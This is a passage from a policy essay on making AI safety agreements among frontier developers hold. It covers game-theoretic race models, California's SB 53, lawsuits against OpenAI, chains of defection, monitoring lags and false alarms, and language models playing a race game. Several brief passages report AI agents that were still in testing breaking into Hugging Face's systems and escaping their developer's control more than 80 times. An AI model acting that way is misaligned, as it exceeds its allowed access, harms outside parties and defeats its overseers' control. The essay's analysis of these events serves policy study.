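Combining rewards for joining with punishment for breaches also works. The paper's payoff matrix implies that if the institution spends a quarter of the budget on rewards for everyone willing to join, and the rest on punishment, the limit rises from 2 to 4. If it spends more than half on rewards, too little remains for punishment, and players join for the money and then defect. The best share to spend on rewards grows with the running cost. Paying nothing for joining is better only when both the budget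 and the running cost are small.

These results assume that a unit spent on reward helps its recipient as much as a unit spent on punishment hurts its target. They also understate one advantage of punishment. The institution spends little on a threat while everyone complies, but it must pay rewards to every complying member indefinitely.

Rewards look worse when rivals have to provide them. In the 2021 model of punishment without promises, a developer could reward a safe rival by slowing itself down to speed the rival up. Han and colleagues found that developers who did this stayed rare, because other safe developers accepted the help without returning it. In the dilemma zone, punishment did at least as well as reward unless rewards slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient even more. But rewards did not suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, so the researchers preferred rewards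 when the risk is unknown and penalties when people know early that it is high.

A government is the natural source of rewards for AI developers. It could offer members of a strict agreement quicker reviews or access to public computing power, as long as they comply. But these rewards would help developers move faster, which conflicts with the aim of pacing frontier development. Legal protection or public contracts might accelerate the race less.

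### What the model takes for granted

In the model, a breach is visible after one round. Real developers may hide one for months, and the penalty weakens the longer the breach stays hidden. With the speeds used above, a punisher slowed to 0.7 still wins if it catches the cheat within the first 36 rounds. An undisturbed cheat finishes in about 67 rounds, so if it is caught much past the halfway point, the punisher can no longer win.

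Discovery is also uncertain. At a risk of 0.4, a developer earns 51 per round if it keeps its word, 91.4 if it cheats and nobody notices, and 1.7 if it cheats and a punisher catches it at once. On average, cheating earns more than keeping its word unless the chance of immediate discovery is above 45 per cent.

The model also assumes that someone can slow down a developer that cheats. Most real penalties are financial instead, and they would have to be very large to have the same effect. At a risk of 0.4, cheating against a developer that keeps its promise earns 40.4 more per round over about 67 rounds, a gain of 2,700 in a race for a prize of 10,000. Even if the authorities caught every cheat, a fine would have to exceed 27 per cent of the prize to cancel that gain.

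In the model, a developer that refuses to promise loses only its rival's restraint. In reality, it may also face angry staff or a hostile government. That pressure could lead developers that would otherwise race openly to sign the agreement, which helps if the penalties for breaking it are strong. If the penalties are weak, the pressure mostly leads these developers to sign and then cheat, and signatories can no longer tell which of the others to trust.

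The fourth assumption is that there are only two developers. A punisher in the model can be safe with one partner and race against another, but a real company has one training programme, so it cannot slow down for Anthropic's benefit while racing against Meta. With six developers, one refusal might lead the other five to abandon restraint. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative results in larger groups, but that seems likely only if the agreement has a workable rule about how many developers must join.

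### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives legal force to promises that developers write for themselves. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

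Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and the National Law Review describe the other duties:

- Review the framework at least once a year, and update it within 30 days of any material change.
- Publish reports on each model's abilities, intended uses, risk assessments and safeguards.
- Send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.
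- Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and do not retaliate against those who use it.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, according to Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A developer that kept its framework and lost customers to a rival that broke its own cannot use this law to punish the breach, so in the model's terms SB 53 provides punishment only by an institution.

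The $1 million fine is small. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. By the calculation above, a single $1 million fine would deter cheating at a risk of 0.4 only if the prize were worth less than about $4 million. A company would face a larger total for several violations, but under the European Union's AI Act, a company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined $300 million.

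*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions because they have the expertise, and the state checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 looks better when judged by the evidence it produces, because a modest fine may be enough to make companies file their reports, even if it would never persuade one to give up its lead over competitors.

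### The first accusations

The first public test came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had written that wording itself, so if a court accepts ambiguity as a defence, developers will have a reason to write vaguely.

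In May OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories, including loss of control. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models since then without publishing any tiers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had assessed its latest models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project noted that this policy does not cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied.

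These complaints came from a group that has no power to sue. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, on its first page. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models before agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and of breaking its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

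After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026). A company already under scrutiny may find stricter rules less burdensome if they also bind its rivals.

### Consumer law, contracts and reputation

Consumer-protection law can work as an opt-in penalty, though nobody designed it as one. A company that falsely assures customers it tests dangerous models under strict control can be sued, while a company that gave no such assurance has not deceived them. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in August by a group of state attorneys general, warned OpenAI that it may have violated such laws.

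Staying silent does not fully protect a developer, because hiding a known danger can also be deceptive. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, claiming that they had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). In the complaint, the state's Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable, which could matter more to a chief executive than a fine paid from company revenue.

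The nuisance claim in California's case does not depend on a promise, because a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can be a nuisance even if it never published a safety policy. The claim therefore resembles a penalty on every unsafe developer, including those that take risks openly, which an opt-in penalty would not cover.

California's suit also asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. An order to halt a kind of testing until the company has fixed its security would delay the company, and a delay is much closer than a fine to the penalty in the model. But courts are slow, and a developer near the end of a short race might finish before a judge ruled.

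Han and colleagues suggest enforcing safety agreements through contracts, which seem the purest form of opt-in penalty because they bind only those who sign. But American courts generally enforce an agreed payment for breach only if it is a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss, and refuse if its purpose is to punish. A developer would struggle to prove how much it had lost because a competitor skipped a safety test. A contract between competitors that limits training would also raise the antitrust problems described earlier. Customers could use contracts more easily. For example, a government department or a bank could require its AI supplier to follow a published framework and cancel the contract if the supplier doesn't.

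Han and colleagues mention public reputation as one way to make punishment effective. Damaging a company's reputation requires no court and little effort from the accuser. The strength of the penalty depends on whether customers, recruits and investors care and have somewhere else to go. Companies that refuse to promise anything also lose some reputation, though perhaps less than a company that breaks its word.

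### Promising less

In the model, a developer promises either full safety or nothing. Under SB 53, it can also promise something easy. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. The law requires a large developer to address certain topics, but the developer decides how strict to be.

Higher fines can lead companies to promise less. Suppose a company is choosing between promising eight weeks of testing before each release and promising four. The longer promise earns it extra trust from customers and rivals, worth 2 units, but the company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance it will have to break that promise. With a fine of 4 units, the expected penalty is 1, so it promises eight weeks. With a fine of 12, the expected penalty is 3, which is more than the extra trust is worth, so it promises four. The larger fine makes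 the company more likely to keep its promise, but the promise is for less testing.

A developer can also weaken a strict promise before it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 requires the developer to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but does not prohibit weakening the promise.

There is little evidence that companies are already promising less because of SB 53. In one respect, OpenAI promised more in the document with legal force, its Frontier Governance Framework, which added an assessment of loss of control that its older policy lacked. How OpenAI handles the framework after the September accusation will be more informative than the text from May.

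Companies may also learn to say less about danger. In November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued five developers for an injunction under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the developers' own warnings at length as evidence that they know the danger, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Lawyers may well advise chief executives to stop giving such estimates, although rivals need those estimates to judge whether an agreement is worthwhile.

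| Penalty | Falls only on those that promised? | Can a developer escape by promising less? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for breaking one's own framework | Partly, since large developers must publish one but choose what it promises | Largely |
| SB 53, for missing reports | No | No |
| Consumer law on misleading statements | Mostly | Mostly, unless it conceals a known danger |
| Public nuisance | No | No |
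| Contract | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of reputation | Partly | Partly |

The remedy for weak promises is a minimum that developers don't set themselves. In the example, a legal minimum of six weeks would make the company promise at least six, whatever the fine. A reward of more than 1 for the stricter promise would make it promise eight weeks again, even with the fine of 12, which is another reason to spend part of an institution's budget on developers that join. Developers could also be required to give several months' notice before relaxing their frameworks, so that they could not drop a safeguard just before releasing the model that needed it.

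Where possible, penalties should delay the developer that breaks the agreement, because breaking it saves time. For instance, a developer that skipped a required test might have to wait 60 days before using its next model for research. A legislature could impose such a delay on every developer that breaks its own published framework.

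## Predicting who will keep to the agreement and who will leave

A penalty has to deter the member with the strongest reason to leave, so a designer needs some idea who that is. The population games described so far are not much help because their developers are interchangeable. Each competes with all the others and may copy any of them. Real companies have different numbers of rivals, and some are further behind than others.

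### When companies compete with only some rivals

Modellers represent such an industry as a network, in which a line joins two companies if they compete with each other and may copy each other. In a regular network, every company has the same number of rivals, as in a square grid where each company competes with its four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most companies have few rivals and a few companies, called hubs, have many. The number of companies with k rivals is typically proportional to 1/k³, so companies with 20 rivals are about an eighth as common as companies with 10. Such a network forms when newcomers mostly link to companies that already have many rivals.

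In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the AI race from *To regulate or not* on several networks. They compared a population of 100 companies that all compete with one another, a grid of 1,024 companies, and scale-free networks of 1,000 companies with an average of four rivals each. Some of the scale-free networks were highly clustered, meaning that two rivals of the same company often competed with each other too. Each company started at random as either always safe or always unsafe. It ran a separate race against each rival, added up its earnings and sometimes copied the strategy of a rival that earned more.

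| Race and risk | Everyone competes with everyone | Square grid | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race, low end of the dilemma zone | Unsafe development prevails | The same | Little improvement |
| Short race, higher in the dilemma zone | Unsafe development prevails | A little safety near the upper boundary | Much more safety, especially with clustering |
| Long race, risk low enough to be worth taking | Safe development prevails anyway | The same | More companies take the risk |
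| Long race, higher risk | Safe development prevails | The same | Some unsafe development persists |

The long races in the table assume that others often discover unsafe development, which is why safety does so well in them.

Limiting each company to a few rivals therefore changes little in this game, as long as every company has the same number of rivals. It can matter a great deal in other games. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models organisations that can attack one another and defend themselves. When organisations interacted only with their neighbours on a grid, the defenders formed clusters that suppressed attacks, and they prevailed under a much wider range of conditions than when every organisation interacted with every other.

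Hubs account for the improvement in the AI race. At a risk of 0.6, a safe company earns 51 from a race against a safe rival, while an unsafe company earns about 61 against a safe rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one. A hub with 20 rivals, each of which has only two rivals itself, usually earns far more in total than they do, so they copy it. If the hub is unsafe, its rivals become unsafe and its earnings fall from about 1,220 to 616. If it is safe, its rivals become safe and it earns 1,020. Being copied therefore raises a safe hub's earnings but lowers an unsafe hub's. At a risk of 0.4, an unsafe hub would still earn 924 after its rivals copied it, which helps explain why hubs make less difference at the low end of the dilemma zone.

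This mechanism depends on adding up earnings from separate races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each company's earnings by its number of rivals, scale-free networks behaved much like the grid. A small unsafe company then scores 61 and a safe hub at most 51, so the hub copies the small company.

Adding up a developer's earnings from all its races is hard to justify for frontier AI, because a race to artificial general intelligence has only one first place, while the hub in the example could win 20 separate prizes. Nearly all frontier developers compete directly with one another, so their network looks more like the population in which everyone competes with everyone. The scale-free result may fit the wider industry better, where a few large companies compete in many markets and most smaller ones compete in one or two. But those markets bring in revenue year after year, as in the model's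 long races, where the hubs preferred to take risks.

### Starting with the best-connected companies

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some companies permanently safe, so that they always developed safely whatever they earned, starting with the hubs, the companies with the most rivals. In a short race at a risk of 0.5, making the hubs permanently safe sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. Adding companies with a middling number of rivals helped less, and the effect soon levelled off. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population of 1,000 companies safe, even when they would have earned more by taking risks. Where every company competed with every other, making a tenth of them permanently safe hardly affected the rest.

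This suggests that an organiser outside the frontier should approach the best-connected companies first. In Hasan and Raja's *Emergence of Cooperation using Commitments and Complex Network Dynamics*, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma took a similar approach. They offered commitments to their wealthiest neighbours, and a single coalition formed in which everyone cooperated.

A permanently safe company is harder to create in a real industry than in a model, because investors would not tolerate its low earnings for long. In the model, at a risk of 0.6, it earns only 0.6 from a race against an unsafe rival. A law could require a company to stay safe, and California's SB 53 already places its main duties on the largest developers, though it lets them choose how much to promise. Even in the model, permanently safe hubs did not end the dilemma in short races, and giving them extra money or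 speed made only a slight difference.

None of the companies in these races make promises. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) adds promises to a game among 10,000 players on a grid. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five and decides whether to promise to contribute to their common pots. A group's agreement takes effect if enough of its members promise. Each player also has one plan for when the agreement takes effect and another for when it does not.

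Without penalties, promises made a difference only when the agreement required three of the five members. Players that never promised took over when the requirement was lower, while only players that promised survived when it was higher, and many of them cheated. When cheats had to pay a large fine, requiring four or five members produced the most cooperation. With a small fine, requiring three or four sustained some cooperation when contributions yielded less.

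When contributions yielded very little and all five members had to promise, the population cycled between three strategies. Cheats replaced players that kept their promises. Players that refused to promise then replaced the cheats, because they contributed just as little and paid no fine. Promise-keepers could then return, since they cooperated among themselves and did not contribute when a neighbour refused to promise. This suggests that a member fined under a real agreement may withdraw so that it can act unsafely without a fine.

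The fine in this model also shrinks as more members cheat. Each group divides a fixed punishment budget equally among its cheats, so a lone cheat loses five times as much as each of five cheats would. Real regulators share this weakness, since an agency with a small staff could pursue one developer vigorously but would struggle to pursue six. Breaking an agreement therefore becomes less risky for each company when others break it too.

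### How one departure can cause others

Six firms have signed an agreement, and each will comply only while enough of its rivals do. Firm A would comply even if nobody else did. B needs at least one complying rival, C needs two, D three, E four and F five. While all six comply, each has five complying rivals, which is enough for every firm. Then A leaves, perhaps because a new owner takes over.

1. The other five firms now have four complying rivals each. F needs five, so it leaves.
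2. B, C, D and E have three each. E needs four, so it leaves.
3. B, C and D have two each, so D leaves.
4. B and C have one each, so C leaves.
5. B has none, so it leaves too.

If F required four complying rivals instead of five, the other five developers would all stay after A left, because each would still have four. The sociologist Mark Granovetter reasoned the same way about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He showed that a tiny difference in one person's willingness to join can decide whether a whole crowd riots.

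Nobody could tell the two agreements apart while all six firms complied. A perfect record therefore says little about whether an agreement would survive its first departure. The damage also depends on who leaves:

| First firm to leave | Firms that still comply if F needs five | Firms that still comply if F needs four |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 5 |
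| F | 5 | 5 |

Under the original requirements, the agreement collapses if its most dependable member leaves, while the departure of the most reluctant one does the least harm. Organisers naturally spend their time on the member that keeps threatening to leave, but they also need to protect the dependable one, for example by making sure its commitment survives a change of owner or chief executive.

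Lowering F's requirement by one greatly reduces the risk of accidents. If each firm has a 10 per cent chance of leaving for reasons of its own, the chance that at least five keep complying rises from 59 to 89 per cent. But the change protects against only one departure. If A and B both leave, everyone else still follows. For the other four to stay after any two departures, no firm could require more than three complying rivals.

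As with a minimum participation rule, greater tolerance also makes deliberately staying out more attractive. In the earlier six-firm example, where each firm gets 7 if all comply, only E and F would gain by leaving under the original requirements. Once F accepts four, any of the six can leave and get 10. A more tolerant agreement therefore needs a penalty for leaving, which must exceed 3 in this example.

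A competitor clause lets a company relax its own promise if a rival goes ahead without similar precautions. Such a clause can be as demanding as F's original requirement. If all six firms had one, any single departure would release the other five. The clause would be less dangerous if it released a company only from the precaution that its rival had dropped, and only after the members had met to discuss it. Waiting for the meeting would also give the rival time to return.

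Companies probably care about which rivals comply as well as how many. A developer might ignore a distant competitor's departure but leave immediately after its closest competitor does. Departures can then spread from one close rival to the next until they reach a company that does not compete with the first one to leave.

### What people did in the race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence about what leads people to abandon precautions. Domingos and Han paired strangers online and told each to act for a company in a technological race, with the same speeds as in the model. In every round, both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100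 points, or both players split the points if they were level. The winner's risk of losing everything rose with its share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at each of the two higher levels. The drop was statistically significant, so players took some account of the risk, but they still made mostly unsafe choices even when it was very high.

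The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. Averaged over the states of the race, the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either option would then choose unsafe development about 70 per cent of the time. People therefore tend to follow a rival, as the chain of departures assumes, but less consistently than firms A to F. Some will stay after a rival leaves, and others will leave when nobody else has.

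The evidence for the claim in the study's title is weaker. When both players had just acted safely, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when Domingos and Han excluded the player's first choice from the analysis. For players who had just acted unsafely against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with those ahead taking more risks. It is plausible that players who are behind will take more risks, and the race models support this, but the experiment is only modest evidence for it.

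Players whose first choice was unsafe also made somewhat more unsafe choices later. The researchers measured each player's appetite for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, but it did not predict how they played. If the same holds for companies, a rival would learn more from a developer's recent conduct than from its chief executive's reputation for boldness or caution.

None of these clues reliably identifies who will cheat next. Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict people's choices from each player's last move, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number. With safe and unsafe choices weighted equally, it was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Members of an agreement can use such clues to decide when to watch one another more closely, but should not accuse anyone based on them.

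### Language models in the same game

Researchers could use language models to rehearse an agreement cheaply before any company signed it, if the models behaved like people in this game. In August 2026 Pham and colleagues compared seven models with 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

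Five of the models also played repeated races at each level of risk. The table gives the percentage of their choices that were unsafe and the percentage that Domingos and Han's imitation model predicts when earnings strongly affect whom players copy.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from the second round on | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Imitation model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
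| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human averages, but its choices depended far less on what its rival had just done. The rival's last move carried 48 per cent of the weight in the algorithm's predictions for people and 7 per cent in those for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its rival much as people did, but chose unsafe development far less often. People also varied more. When a second algorithm sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

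The models also responded strongly to descriptions of their character. When the researchers changed a company executive's description from very cautious to very fond of risk, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulation that casts a language model as a reckless developer will therefore mostly reproduce its author's opinion of that developer.

In the version with three to five companies, the researchers ran 180 races in which copies of the same model played one another:

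| Unsafe choices (%) | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84 | 87 | 84 |
| GPT-5-nano | 16 | 27 | 22 |

Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. This fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking. But the pattern reversed when the description made the executive more risk-seeking. This may be because taking risks moves a player ahead faster, so players already taking risks tend to be in front. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

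It is also unclear how well the models understood the race, because Pham and colleagues ran their full comprehension test on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. For now, language models are a poor substitute for people in trial runs of an agreement, and it is far from certain that people in a 20-minute online game behave as companies would.

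### Six companies that plan ahead

The main objection to the population and network models is that the frontier has about half a dozen companies, too few for chance events to average out, and these companies plan ahead as well as imitate. Imitation also needs a series of races, so that companies can see which behaviour won the last one, but a race to artificial general intelligence may happen only once.

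The small number turns out to matter less than one might expect. From the formulas that Bashir and colleagues set out for imitation in a population of M players, it follows that imitation favours behaviour A over behaviour B if

(M − 2)π(A,A) + Mπ(A,B) > Mπ(B,A) + (M − 2)π(B,B)

For a large M, this is the risk-dominance test used earlier. In a short race with s = 1.5, safe development passes the test when the risk is above about 0.78. With six companies racing in pairs, the boundary rises to 0.83 because an unsafe company lowers the average earnings of its few rivals, the same effect that helped mimics in a group of six. The dilemma zone is therefore slightly wider when there are fewer imitators.

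Defenders of the models can also answer the point about planning, because players who calculate carefully could end up with much the same strategies as players who imitate others. Domingos and Han worked out the Nash equilibria of their two-player race, which are pairs of strategies that neither player can improve on by switching alone. They allowed four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At the two lower levels of risk, the equilibrium strategies were always unsafe and the copier that starts unsafe. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium strategy was the copier that starts safe. Imitation favoured the same strategies at each level.

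The two methods agree, which supports the mathematics but is weaker evidence about how people behave. At the highest risk, the model with strong imitation predicts that 2 per cent of choices will be unsafe, but 56 per cent of people's choices were. The model fits people best when earnings hardly affect whom they copy. At the best-fitting value of β, 0.01, a player would copy someone who earned 50 points more with a probability of only 62 per cent. A model with that much randomness can match many patterns of behaviour.

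The predictions most likely to hold for six developers that plan ahead are the ones that come directly from the payoffs. Whether a race between two developers is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt does not depend on how many others exist or how they learn. A penalty larger than the gain from cheating deters a company that calculates its payoffs at least as well as it deters one that imitates others. The human experiment also supports the prediction that one unsafe developer makes others more likely to follow, though only in pairs.

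Predictions about the long-run share of time spent in each strategy, about cycles, and about the gradual disappearance of punishers deserve much less confidence, because they depend on developers copying one another over many rounds and occasionally switching strategies at random. Predictions about the power of hubs also deserve much less confidence, at least among frontier developers.

The chain of departures is harder to predict when members plan ahead. A might stay because it can see that everyone else would follow it out. But if F hears that A is for sale, it may leave before the sale goes through to avoid losing time to its rivals, and that could start the chain even if A is never sold. The members can reduce this guesswork by stating in the agreement which departures would release each of them. F may exaggerate its requirement to win concessions, but the others will know that it is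 asking for five members to stay, and can try to bargain it down to four before anyone leaves.

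## Watching whether rivals keep their word

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but added that an "enforceable agreement" would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Part of the difficulty is that developers can't respond to a breach until they discover it, and in the meantime the developer that broke the agreement gains ground on those still keeping it. How quickly the others need to discover the breach depends on how dangerous the race is and how much a lead is worth.

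### Two developers and a safety line

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model of pacing, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety, meaning the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below this level. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. A hazard of 0.06 a year means roughly a 6 per cent chance that disaster happens in the coming year and permanently ends both firms' profits.

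Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing** means developing at full speed whatever happens.
- **Pacing** means racing up to the safety line and then moving along it at speed g. Firms that are level but slightly above the line pause until safety catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader does whatever pays best, which may be to wait for it.

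If both firms slow down from racing to pacing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, which is more, because its rival does not slow down too. These two amounts are the cutoffs that divide the model into three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- If it is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable.
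- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the hazard grows with the distance above the line, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year, profits grow by 8 per cent a year if both race, and safety advances at half the racing speed. If both firms advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow by 4 per cent a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or about 16.7, times its current annual profit. If both race, each is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.08 + hazard) times its current annual profit. With α = 0.16 and β = 0.08, the cutoffs are 0.04 and 0.08.

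| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 16.7 | 25 | Racing only |
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 16.7 | Both, just |
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 12.5 | Both |
| 0.10 | 16.7 | 8.3 | Pacing only |

The two values compare the firms' payoffs when both make the same choice. At a hazard of 0.06, each firm would prefer that both paced, but they may still race forever because neither can get the other to pace just by slowing down itself.

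If each firm sees the other's speed instantly, pacing can last exactly when it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. A firm that breaks away immediately faces a racing rival and gets only the value of racing, so it gains nothing by leaving. With any delay in seeing the other's speed, a firm that cheats gets more than the value of racing, so pacing may fail even when both firms prefer it to racing.

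Firms already above the line remain exposed to disaster while they pause, so at a hazard of 0.06, pausing is worth more than racing only if safety will catch up within about 3.2 years. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.8 times racing speed instead of 0.5, pacing could be stable at any hazard above 0.016.

All this assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on where the safety line is. Real developers know neither.

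### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms keep new models private for a fixed lag. A model earns money, adds to the risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the lag ends. A firm that cheats can therefore race unnoticed and build up a lead. When the rival finds out, it races as well, but it never closes the gap because both firms are then moving at top speed. Until disaster strikes, the cheating firm earns more than it would have if the two were level.

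A longer lag makes cheating more attractive. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can survive any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. If the hazard is between the two and never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing can last only up to a certain lag. The table applies the published formula to the example with a hazard of 0.06, varying the value of a lead while keeping α − β at 0.08.

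| α | Extra profit after racing for a year while the rival paces | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 8% | About 10 years |
| 1 | 65% | About 8 months |
| 2 | 172% | Under 4 months |

If customers switch readily to the best model, as many do in AI, the lower rows are probably more realistic, and a lag of a few months could determine whether an agreement survives. With α = 1, the longest lag an agreement can survive also rises with the hazard, from about 4 months at 0.05 to about 20 months at 0.10. Checks therefore have to be fastest when the risk is only just high enough to justify an agreement.

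The model understates one danger of secrecy because it assumes that a hidden AI system does no harm until its developer deploys it. The agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July were still in testing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with evaluators inside the companies, such as staff from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. This should help in their September model, but faster news can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, their July paper, a firm can only stop for good, its rival learns of this after a random delay, and each fears that the other may be a type that never stops. In one example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop:

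- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both firms can still stop together, because waiting to see whether the other has really stopped is too costly.
- If news is somewhat faster, waiting becomes cheap. Each firm wants to see the other stop first, and both race until disaster.
- If news takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

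The example uses an extreme hazard of 1 per year, so these particular delays shouldn't be used as targets. But it suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm if trust is low, and that an agreement should penalize developers that are still waiting to see what rivals do after the agreed date for slowing down.

### False alarms

In both of these models, information may arrive late but is always accurate. Edward Green and Robert Porter studied the opposite problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The members of their cartel cannot see how much the others sell, only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if demand is weak. To deter cheating, they start a price war whenever the price drops below a set level, and return to cooperation after a fixed time.

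In equilibrium nobody cheats, so a fall in demand triggers every price war, and the firms it hurts have all kept the agreement. The members may know this, but they have to start the price war anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma described at the start illustrate the trade-off. Two developers get 6 each per round if both hold back and 5 each if both race, while one that races alone gets 7. Suppose a check each round raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if a developer is racing and 5 per cent of the time if it is not. After any alarm, both race for a fixed number of rounds. One round is too few to deter cheating, but two are enough. Two honest developers would then spend about a sixth of their time racing because of false alarms, and would average 5.84 per round instead of 6.

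Punishing forever would be much worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure, which works when nobody makes a mistake. But with six honest developers and the same error rate, a quarterly check would raise at least one false alarm in 26 per cent of quarters, so an agreement that ended at the first alarm would last less than a year on average.

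Alarms are much more reliable when a second, independent check confirms them. If one developer in twenty is racing at any time, only 46 per cent of alarms from a single check are genuine, compared with 93 per cent of those confirmed by a second. Waiting for confirmation also cuts the chance of any false finding against the six in a year from 71 to 6 per cent, but it lowers the chance of catching a cheat in a given quarter from 80 to 64 per cent. The second check has to use different evidence, because two evaluators who read the same misleading chart will make the same mistake.

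### What company reports leave out

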